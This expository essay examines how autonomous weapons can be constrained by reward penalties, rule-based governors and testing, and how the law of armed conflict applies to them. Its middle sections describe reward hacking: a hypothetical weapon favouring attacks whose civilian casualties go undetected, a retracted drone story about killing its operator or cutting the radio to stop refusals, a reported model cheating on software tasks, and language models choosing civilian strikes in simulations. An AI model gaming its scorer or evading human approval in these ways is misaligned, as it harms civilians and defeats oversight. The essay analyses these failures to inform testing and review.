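A program can also decide when a penalty applies. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) does this with a normative supervisor, which translates the agent's situation and the applicable rules into a logic of duties and permissions where an exception can override a general rule. A theorem prover works out what the rules require, and the supervisor uses the result to decide whether to punish the agent. Designers therefore don't have to list every forbidden action in every state.

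Neufeld reports that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that, in this line of work, the agent learns the expected reward and the expected number of violations separately for each action. It then selects the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to choose among them. Counting each violation as 1,000 instead of 1 would not change how the actions rank.

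Strictly ranking the avoidance of violations above reward causes problems when a weapon can't be certain that an attack is lawful. Suppose that holding fire brings no reward and no violations, attack A brings 10 points and an expected 0.001 violations, and attack B brings 50 points and an expected 0.2 violations. Under a strict ranking, the weapon always holds fire. If the designers treat anything up to 0.01 expected violations as equally acceptable, it chooses A, and no reward could make it choose B. This improves on a penalty, which a large enough reward for B could outweigh. But the designers have to choose the tolerance, and 0.01 means accepting up to one expected violation per hundred attacks.

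The restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, handles rules that depend on what has happened so far. Its inventors gave the agent extra reward for satisfying a logical formula about a sequence of events. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalised violations instead. If a rule applies only in certain situations, an agent rewarded for compliance may also collect points when the rule does not apply, and so learn to prolong the task. A drone that earned points for every minute without harming a civilian could learn to circle indefinitely. With a penalty, the formula might describe a violation, such as firing before giving a warning. The program tracks whether the agent has given a warning and adds this to the agent's input.

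*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) sets penalties with an algorithm instead of by trial and error. The designers rank the rules, and the algorithm computes the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. The paper proves that any optimal policy under these penalties first minimises violations of the highest rule, then violations of the next, and so on. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's impossibility result, which concerns the order of all policies, because the proof covers only the optimal ones.

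They tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The higher-ranked rule was to reach the market before sunset, and the lower-ranked rule was to avoid dangerous areas. The merchant crossed one dangerous area that lay on the only way to the market but avoided a second, even though the route through it had more to collect.

The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline had higher priority. A penalty has to outweigh what the agent could gain by breaking the rule, and this gain need not match the rule's importance. A legal reviewer therefore cannot tell which rule has priority by comparing the penalties.

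In another test, the designers changed a rule without retraining the agent. They forbade the merchant to cut wood, but after 15 steps they allowed it to cut some if it had none. It left the first tree alone, cut wood from a later one, and then obeyed the ban again. This works because the agent keeps separate estimates for each rule, which designers can switch on or off. A weapon with the same feature could follow new rules of engagement mid-mission.

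The proof has limits that matter for weapons. It covers only optimal policies and assumes that the agent receives correct labels, such as "dangerous area". It also concerns the discounted number of violations, in which later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation twenty steps away counts as only 0.12 of an immediate one, so the agent may prefer two later violations to one now. Although the merchant's world is very small, computing the penalties for the sunset test took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 gigabytes of memory, which Neufeld and colleagues consider a heavy computational demand.

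In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) applied neural networks to a larger problem, a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The 2025 algorithm cannot handle an environment of this size, so they searched for suitable penalties by trying many combinations. The 2025 proof does not cover penalties found this way.

Neufeld and colleagues also gave up the strict ranking, allowing a large improvement on a lower rule to outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one. Where every action carries some risk of breaking the highest rule, an agent with a strict ranking may ignore its task and all the other rules to reduce that risk very slightly. They report better performance overall with the change. This is sensible in a game, but in war it would mean that the rule against attacking civilians could give way slightly to something less important,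 so a designer would have to exempt that rule from trade-offs. They acknowledge that correct labels are a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that another system, such as one that detects objects in images, could supply them.

### Guarantees, perception and control

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs from perception | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Nothing absolute; violations become less likely where they cost more than they gain | Correct labels in training, and field conditions close to those in training | The developer, usually by retraining |
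| Constraint | The weapon takes no action that the program classes as forbidden | Correct facts before it fires | In the governor, planners set the rules of engagement for each mission; changing the stored laws of war needs two-key permission |
| Guilt | Weapons become unavailable once recorded damage passes a limit | A correct damage report after it fires | Designers or commanders set the limits; an operator can override them |

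Combining the methods gives less protection than one might expect, because a single mistake can make several of them fail. If a hoe is misidentified as a rifle in the camera image, a policy trained by reward may propose the attack and the governor may approve it on the same evidence. The adaptor may then record the person killed as a fighter, unless troops reach the body and report otherwise. An additional check helps most when it uses different information, such as data from a second type of sensor or a list of hospitals compiled independently of the weapon's camera.

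A rule that is easy to change lets a commander respond quickly to events, but it also complicates approval. The governor's rules are marked active or inactive, and the design allows operator overrides. Approval of the software with every prohibition active doesn't cover using it with some switched off, so the approval would have to specify the settings and who may change them.

### Matthias's objections

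The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) considers the idea of a governor misleading and dangerous. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, he argues that the comparison with a steam engine hides a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. An army that uses a war robot wants to win, and the governor may stop the robot from attacking when an attack would help.

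In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias said that a secret circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement and that only a few developers know what the code will do. The enemy has an obvious interest in how the robot behaves but cannot inspect the code. Matthias wanted independent outsiders to design the moral components, with public access to the code and democratic control.

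This is the strongest part of the critique, because no improvement in the logic would answer it. Armies have reasons to want lawful weapons, including legal liability, their reputation and the treatment of their own prisoners. Arkin's group also included some safeguards, such as two-key permission for changing the laws of war and external review of anyone who overrides the guilt limit. But these depend largely on the same armed forces whose interests Matthias distrusts. Inspection by outsiders would be a better answer, and explicit rules would make it easier, since an inspector can read a list of prohibitions but not the weights of a neural network. If the rules were published in full, however, an enemy could learn the exact conditions and stay within them while continuing to fight.

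Matthias also argues that Arkin confuses laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the interview, he cites two rules for the Kosovo conflict. One protects civilian objects, and the other makes an enemy aircraft a lawful target when it flies in enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering every aircraft there, including airliners, and concludes that the rules contradict each other. As quoted, though, the second rule covers only enemy aircraft, so the two conflict only if that includes civilian ones. Even then, the governor would block the attack if it recognised the aircraft as civilian, because it checks prohibitions before obligations.

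The broader complaint is stronger. Rules of engagement reflect policy as well as law, and a government may tighten or loosen them for political reasons, so calling the program that enforces them "ethical" overstates what it does. Arkin's design records the source of each rule, which lets a reviewer tell a legal prohibition from a mission order, but all its rules come from the law or the military.

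According to Matthias, the governor's design also equates morality with using negative feedback to correct deviations from a reference action. This describes the adaptor better than the governor, which checks an attack before it happens. His related point that such a system leaves out conscience and dissent applies to both. In the interview, he recalls people who refused orders under the Third Reich and soldiers who would not fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring, and says a machine would have fired.

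A governor would block every order that broke a prohibition on its list, whereas most soldiers in those armies obeyed such orders. Matthias concedes that engineers can reliably stop a machine from repeating a specific error, while prison does not reliably stop a criminal from reoffending. But a regime that orders a massacre can first delete the prohibition that would prevent it, which is easier than changing a soldier's conscience.

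## How reward training fails and what tests can show

A weapon can learn to attack unlawfully even if its designers penalise unlawful attacks heavily and nobody deletes a rule. Training makes the system better at earning points, which only approximate what the designers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Wrong generalisation can occur even when the scores were correct throughout training, because the system learned a rule that goes wrong in new situations.

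### Harm that the scorer misses

In a hypothetical example, a scoring program subtracts 100 points for each civilian casualty it detects. The weapon can attack the target in an open street, where a camera can count the dead, or bring down a building, where rubble hides most of them. Both attacks earn the same reward for destroying the target.

| | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian casualties per attack | 0.2 | 0.3 |
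| Share of casualties the scorer detects | 95% | 40% |
| Expected penalty | 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 |
| Expected penalty if the scorer detected every casualty | 20 | 30 |

Training favours B, although B harms 50% more people than A. B scores better because information about the undetected casualties never reaches the learning algorithm. This can happen even if the weapon has no concept of concealment.

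A heavier penalty makes the problem worse. At 1,000 points per detected casualty, A loses 190 points and B loses 120, so B's lead grows from 7 points to 70. B keeps its lead until the scorer detects about 63% of B's casualties. Designers could correct the score by dividing each penalty by its detection rate, which at the original penalty would give 20 points for A and 30 for B. But to learn the detection rate, someone has to count the casualties the scorer missed, for instance by searching the rubble after a sample of attacks.

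A simulation avoids part of this problem because its scoring program has a list of every civilian. The program can still miss harm that its designers did not model. If it counts only deaths and injuries from blast, cutting the power to a hospital carries no penalty, and training will favour the power cut over an attack that injures one passer-by.

Scores based on records of real operations could miss far more. By the count of the journalists Khan and Gopal, a scorer that relied on the coalition's own findings in northern Iraq would have penalised fewer than one in 31 of the airstrikes that killed civilians.

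Current evidence that trained systems exploit such gaps comes from software agents, not weapons. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate.

### Learning the wrong rule

Suppose in a simulation every surrendering soldier drops his rifle, stands up and raises both hands. The scorer correctly penalises every attack on such a soldier. The policy might learn to spare anyone who has clearly given up, or anyone with two raised hands. Both rules earn the same total in the simulation, so the scores cannot favour one over the other.

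The rules "spare anyone who surrenders" and "spare anyone who raises two hands" give different results when a soldier with a broken arm raises only one hand, or when a man lies face down with his arms spread. A policy that learned to look for two raised hands will shoot both men. A larger penalty would not have prevented this, because neither rule incurred a penalty during training. More accurate scoring would not have helped either. The designers needed to think of other kinds of surrender and include them in training.

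A weapon that fails in this way still finds people, aims well and hits them, so its operators may notice nothing unusual until someone examines who died.

The two failures need different checks. A reviewer can check for reward hacking by comparing the scores with a record of harm compiled independently of the scoring program. That comparison cannot reveal wrong generalisation in a simulation where the scores were right. To detect wrong generalisation, the reviewer needs to test the system in new situations where the intended rule would lead to different actions from the other rules the system might have learned.

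### The drone that did not attack its operator

The best-known story of a weapon exploiting its reward is about a test that never took place. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human made the final decision on each strike. *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, published by IoT World Today, reports that the drone earned points for destroying missile sites. According to the conference report quoted by Willison (2023), the drone attacked the operator because his refusals interfered with that goal.

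The society published a correction on 2 June 2023. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and described the simulation as a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, either in reality or in simulation. According to The War Zone, a defence news site, he maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

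The story is therefore not evidence of what a trained drone has done. Its plausibility depends on whether the drone needs approval to fire or may fire unless the operator refuses. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator refuses half the strikes, so the drone earns 50 points. If it may fire unless he refuses, killing him raises the total to 100. If it needs approval, killing him reduces the total to zero, unless the drone can produce the approval signal itself.

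Even with the first design, the drone could learn to attack the operator only if it tried doing so during training, in a simulation where he was a possible target and his death stopped his refusals. If killing him carried a penalty, the drone could still get a higher score by disabling the radio. Requiring approval before every strike removes both incentives, though the drone then depends on a human and a working radio link.

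### Learned pilots that kept to the rules

Flights by the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, are evidence on the other side. They were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. DARPA (2023) recounts that in August 2020 the winning AI agent in an early, fully simulated contest defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a dogfight. It won all five rounds, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

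The agents for the real aircraft learned by reward in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could have won with a turn that would break a real aircraft. The team added the rule before live flights began. The omission did no harm because the engineers knew the F-16's structural limits and could write them down.

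In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, passing within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit with a switch to disengage the AI. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they never had to use it during the dogfights.

The claim that the agents kept to human rules comes from a DARPA video, in which one speaker says there were "no violations of the training rules" and describes those rules as codifying norms of safety and ethics. The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* attributes the words to Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School. The War Zone also quotes them in *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, but could not readily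 identify the speaker. The claim does not appear in DARPA's short written announcement, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), or in Kohler's official release. It therefore rests on one spoken sentence from the team that ran the tests, and that sentence does not give the number of engagements or list the rules.

Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* quotes DARPA on "ethical requirements" that included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. A rule about clear avenues of fire partly resembles the duty to protect bystanders. But the opponent was a known military aircraft, and a dogfight of this kind involves no surrenders, no wounded and no weighing of civilian deaths against military advantage. The agents also did not select their targets. In the earlier dogfights, human operators locked onto the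 target while the AI flew the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

Reward training may not fully explain the clean record. The War Zone describes "safety trips" that kept the aircraft within its flight limits, helped it avoid collisions and restricted the use of weapons. Judging what the agents had learned would require knowing how often these safeguards blocked their proposed actions. It would also require knowing how well the agents fought, because an agent that keeps its distance will break few rules but will rarely win. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win and loss record for national security reasons.

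Still, the flights suggest that a system trained to win need not break every rule that gets in its way. If the official account is right, learned agents with safeguards around them pursued a competitive goal while respecting limits that engineers could measure, such as the distance to another aircraft. That is encouraging for a rule such as "do not enter this zone", but it has little bearing on whether a system can recognise a man who is trying to surrender.

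DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. This time the AI itself locked onto the target, a T-38 training jet. That is closer to what an autonomous weapon does, but the testers sent up the jet to be intercepted, so the flights do not show whether the AI can tell a fighter from an airliner. In a separate trial, the Air Force evaluated updated constraints meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by their operators, but DefenseScoop gives no results.

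### What a clean test record supports

A weapon can complete 300 test encounters without an unlawful attack and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in 1% of encounters, its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher failure rates make a clean run even less likely, so after such a run statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For n independent trials without a failure, the upper bound p satisfies

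(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | About 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

For 14 trials, the shortcut would give 21%, and the table shows the exact figure. Fourteen is a realistic number of trials for flight tests. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests of a program that keeps the X-62A within set limits even when a human pilot deliberately pushes against them, and reports success at all 14 test points. If these are treated as independent trials, the result is compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five. The engineers chose the test points to cover different combinations of limits, which helps find faults but gives a poor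 estimate of how often they occur.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Bringing it back to 1% takes about 470 trials in total, with no more than one failure. Even a very low failure rate can lead to deaths once a force uses a weapon widely. At a rate of one unlawful attack per 10,000 encounters, 50,000 encounters would produce five unlawful attacks on average.

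### Why the bound holds only for the conditions tested

The formula assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the weapon will meet in use. Even when they are, testing can miss failures in rare situations. Imagine a weapon that shoots everyone who surrenders, in a war where one encounter in 1,000 involves a surrender. There is a 74% chance that 300 random trials include no surrender, so the weapon will probably pass. The test would correctly indicate that its overall failure rate is below 1%, even though it fails every time someone surrenders.

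Testers can stage surrenders and report those results separately. If they want an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for each of twenty situations, such as a white flag at night or a wounded man in a doorway, they need 300 trials of each without a failure, or 6,000 in all. They also have to think of the situations to test.

The trials must also be independent. Testing the weapon 300 times on one simulated street, with only the people's positions slightly changed, provides much less information than testing it on 300 different streets. If the weapon mistakes a particular kind of farm tool for a rifle and no one on that street carries that tool, repeating the run will never reveal the mistake.

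Test results are also harder to interpret when the software changes between tests. The X-62A team reprogrammed its agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 test flights. That is a sensible way to develop an aircraft, but it means the 21 flights did not all test the final version. Testing many versions and choosing one that passes can also make a poor system look good. If a developer tests twenty versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one completes 300 trials without a failure. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, and have the chosen one tested again on new cases.

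Nobody can stage 30,000 live encounters, so developers who need trials on the scale shown in the table have reason to turn to simulation. But a bound from simulated trials applies only to the simulated world. When the learned agents first flew the X-62A, the programme's manager said that the team met no major issues but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results", as The Debrief reports. A small difference may not matter much in how an aircraft turns, but one between a simulated face and a real one could decide whether the weapon recognises a person as wounded.

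An enemy can also look for the conditions in which a weapon fails. If soldiers discover that it mistakes civilians in high-visibility jackets for combatants, they can move among road workers so that it fires on the workers. Such encounters may be common a month after a test that included almost none.

Finally, a test counts only the failures that evaluators detect. If they detect 40% of unlawful attacks, 300 trials with no detected failure support an upper bound of 2.5% on the rate of unlawful attacks, rather than 1%. Using the same program to score both training and testing is especially risky, because a weapon that learned to cause harm the program misses would also pass the test.

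Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning agents for systems on which safe flight depends, because such agents were hard to understand and verify. A legal review of a weapon would face at least the same difficulty, since it has to examine the weapon's use against people as well as its safety in the air.

### Testing language models on targeting decisions

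Some researchers have measured targeting decisions directly. In October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute published *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which compares three general-purpose language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1) in simulated air conflicts.

Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each model. Each model ran ten simulations of a conflict in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. In each simulation, the same model controlled all six fictional nations. Over 14 turns, each nation chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites, such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

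The benchmark has four measures. The first two are the average numbers of civilian and dual-use strikes per simulation. The other two use an estimate of the civilian deaths each strike would cause. Drinkall calculated these estimates by averaging the death tolls of three historical attacks on each kind of target, and they range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The third measure is the average estimate across a model's civilian and dual-use strikes, and the fourth is the highest estimate in each simulation, averaged over all simulations.

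| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 |

Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 had a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1 was also significantly more likely than either other model to attack a civilian site at least once in a simulation. The models hardly differed on dual-use strikes, which are not automatically unlawful but require assessing how the target is used and how much civilian harm is likely.

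These figures look more or less alarming depending on what counts as a trial. Each simulation has 252 choices, because six nations choose three actions on each of 14 turns. Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian site in about one choice out of 280, but in one simulation out of six. Developers who advertise a failure rate should have to say whether it is per decision, per attack or per mission.

The civilian strikes are harder to excuse than mistakes by a weapon with a poor camera, because the models chose from a list that named the targets and didn't have to recognise a hospital from the air. In this experiment, a model could comply with the principle of distinction by avoiding five options.

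The average estimate of civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike also rose as the simulations went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would have missed this increase. A reviewer of a weapon or planning system that operates for days would want tests that last as long as a mission, with each decision affecting the next.

The benchmark has limits, most of which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* acknowledges. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The scenario omitted the uncertainty of real war, and the estimates of deaths can differ greatly from the number a particular attack would cause. The benchmark did not compare the models with human officers, so the results cannot show whether people would have chosen better. The models are no longer current, and none was a version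 that an armed force had adapted for its own use. The benchmark's value for training by legal penalties lies in measuring a model's behaviour afterwards.

Drinkall contrasts this method with a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave language models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted how often the models refused. The two methods test different things, since a model might refuse an order to bomb a refugee camp and still choose to bomb one when planning a campaign by itself. A system that both takes orders and makes plans would need both tests.

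### Trying to measure ethical readiness

In January 2024, DARPA called for proposals on more general ways to measure the ethical performance of autonomous weapons, through its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme runs for 24 months in two phases, according to Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. It aims to produce numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a system is to act in it. It does not develop weapons or the algorithms that control them.

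In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, to build software that generates many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA intends the tools to be open to anyone, so outsiders could repeat a developer's tests.

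The programme measures systems against "military operational values", and DARPA makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of its work. A weapon that carries out its commander's wishes may be reliable without being lawful. Scoring obedience and legal compliance separately would prevent a high score for obedience from concealing unlawful attacks, as it could if a benchmark combined the two in one number.

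Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, developed one such measure with Alan Wagner and two engineers at Lockheed Martin, using DARPA funding. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes the measure, called "Autonomous Readiness Levels", which rates a weapon separately on each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

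Each rating begins with a whole number. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means minimal legal compliance, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers are percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters can follow the number to mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. For example, A means that the weapon actively tries to reduce civilian casualties, even when doing so has drawbacks, and B means that it takes account of honour. A weapon rated 1A would meet the legal minimum and have ability A.

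To reach a rating, the evaluators start from the claim that the weapon acts ethically. They divide it into smaller claims until they reach ones that observations can support directly. They also score three things:

- the ethical difficulty of the mission
- the weapon's ethical capability, judged from records of its design and testing
- its ethical activity, meaning its behaviour across many simulated variations of the mission

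The evaluators set the difficulty and capability scores before any simulation begins, so part of the result depends on documents rather than conduct. The proposal does not give the formula for combining the three scores and reports no test results.

Computer-generated variations would allow the thousands of trials needed to establish a low failure bound, but the bound would cover only the kinds of situation that the software can generate. In the proposal's worked example, the convoy scene from the governor's simulations, software could move the taxi to ten thousand different positions without ever producing an unmarked clinic.

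The scale also rests on a legal error. Arkin and colleagues define proportionality as using no more force than the military objective requires, the same mistake Lin and colleagues made in 2008. The military lawyer who sets the baseline would have to correct this definition before a rating of 1 could indicate compliance with the law.

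## Whether the law requires human judgement

A weapon could pass every test a reviewer devised and still be unlawful to use if the law of armed conflict requires people to make the judgements that the weapon makes. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this, although they share a starting point.

### Whom the rules bind

Protocol I places duties on states, on other parties to a conflict, and on the people who command and fight, but none on weapons. The GGE on LAWS, a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, wrote in its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

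Legally, then, a machine neither obeys nor breaks the rule against attacking the wounded. If a weapon shoots a man who has surrendered, its users and their state may have broken Article 41. If the weapon spares him, its behaviour conforms to the rule, but only its users have complied with the law. The legal question is whether a commander who knows how the weapon behaves may use it in a given place against given targets.

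No rule requires the machine itself to obey the law, which answers the objection that a machine cannot obey a law it cannot understand. This also limits what a good training record can prove. The record describes a piece of equipment, and the commander has to take it into account, much as an artillery officer does with how widely shells scatter.

The United States agrees on whom the rules bind. Its *Law of War Manual* treats distinction and proportionality as duties of persons, and adds that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. Someone with a weapon that selects its own targets must not use it if he expects excessive civilian harm. He may also have to take more precautions than he would with a simpler weapon, such as monitoring it or having it switch itself off after a set time.

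The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before forces receive it. These rules are policy, so the department could relax them without breaking a treaty.

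### Judging by results

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, read the law permissively in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They separate whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether a particular use of it is, two questions that critics often merge. They hold that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if, in every setting for which its users intend it, they could not direct it at a military objective or could not limit its effects. Like Wood, they therefore think a weapon that recognises targets poorly can be lawful in the right setting.

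On proportionality, Schmitt and Thurnher thought that software could estimate civilian harm, since armed forces already had procedures for doing so, but they doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage. They proposed that people program a conservative limit in advance, such as a maximum level of civilian harm for destroying a single tank, and adjust it as the campaign changed. People would exercise judgement in setting the limit, and a commander would do so in deciding to launch the weapon, but no one would have to make a new decision for each target.

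In his 2023 article on the concept of "the human", Kevin Jon Heller also judges weapons by how well their use complies with the law. He objects to treating a human decision as a safeguard in itself, because people often make poor decisions in combat.

The treaty text gives this reading considerable support. Articles 48 and 51 prohibit attacks on civilians without specifying who or what must pick out each target. Navies have also used homing torpedoes for decades without anyone selecting the exact propeller noise a torpedo will follow. But the rule on proportionality refers to the harm an attacker *expects* and the advantage he *anticipates*, so somebody must have formed an expectation before the attack. The longer a weapon operates alone, the harder it is to identify an expectation that covers what it eventually does.

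### The Red Cross reading

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also starts from the premise that the law binds people, but draws a stricter conclusion. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that this takes human judgement about the specific context. One reason it gives is that Article 57 addresses some duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must still judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful, and must judge for themselves whether an object is a military objective.

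The wording specifies who has the duty but not how that person must perform it. A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target. If a tested recognition system is more accurate than any available soldier, using it may be the best way to fulfil that duty.

The duty to call off an attack is harder to reconcile with the permissive reading. Under Article 57, this duty arises once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not lawful, and this cannot become apparent to anyone if no person is watching. A defender of autonomous weapons could answer that the weapon's own sensors and software can detect the problem and abort the attack. The ICRC does not accept that such features are enough by themselves. It also holds that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse failing to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed, such as warning civilians or having a person intervene.

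The ICRC does not, however, require a person to choose every individual target. It accepts that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, military radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. No commander decides about each incoming missile. For the ICRC, the person who activates the weapon exercises the human judgement, and must be able to foresee that every possible strike will be lawful. This is possible for a class of targets whose status is stable. A warship remains a military objective throughout the mission, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon.

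The two readings are therefore closer than their slogans make them sound. Both allow a commander to judge in advance, and both hold him responsible for the choice of setting. They differ over how much of the later judgement he may leave to the machine when a target's status can change after launch.

They may also differ over what counts as one attack. The later edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges other views. Under this definition, Wood's drone carries out a separate attack when it engages the cleaner holding the mop.

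Counting attacks this way also means the advantage from one strike cannot normally justify excessive harm from another. The ICRC allows an exception for strikes that share an aim. If a force sends several autonomous weapons against radars to open a path through an air-defence system, it may consider what each strike contributes to that aim. The aim must be finite and defined, so "winning the war" would not qualify.

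### Attacks on people

The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage a realistic combat situation where autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft looks the same on camera whether he means to sell the weapons for his own profit or to help the enemy. In the first case he keeps his protection from attack, but in the second he is taking part in hostilities and loses it while he does so.

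White flags are another example. Some states, including Belgium and France, interpret a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, interpret it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may also move much like one preparing to raise it.

These cases show that a weapon needs cautious rules, but not all of them show that it needs human judgement. A weapon could hold fire at every white flag, which is safe on either interpretation because the law also protects envoys who advance under one. It could treat the thief as a civilian unless it had better information. The ICRC's claim that only humans can reliably assess the context is partly about performance, and the paper gives no error rates for people or machines. The rifle example is a stronger argument for human judgement, because holding fire whenever the movement is ambiguous could get friendly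 soldiers killed.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It compares this proposal with how states regulated landmines. States first tried to make mines safer with fences, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. Most states later judged these measures insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned those mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful.

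A reviewer cannot treat the proposed ban as existing law. The ICRC says its recommendations are grounded in existing rules, but also that existing law does not answer every question and that states disagree about what it requires. The ICRC thinks a reviewer's decision to approve an autonomous weapon for use against people would be very hard to defend, but no treaty expressly bans all such weapons.

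### Weapons that nobody can explain

The ICRC also argues that some learning systems may be unlawful wherever a force uses them. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. According to the ICRC, a system whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain falls under this prohibition, because using it is like firing blind. It is most worried about systems that keep learning after an attack begins, which it says would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

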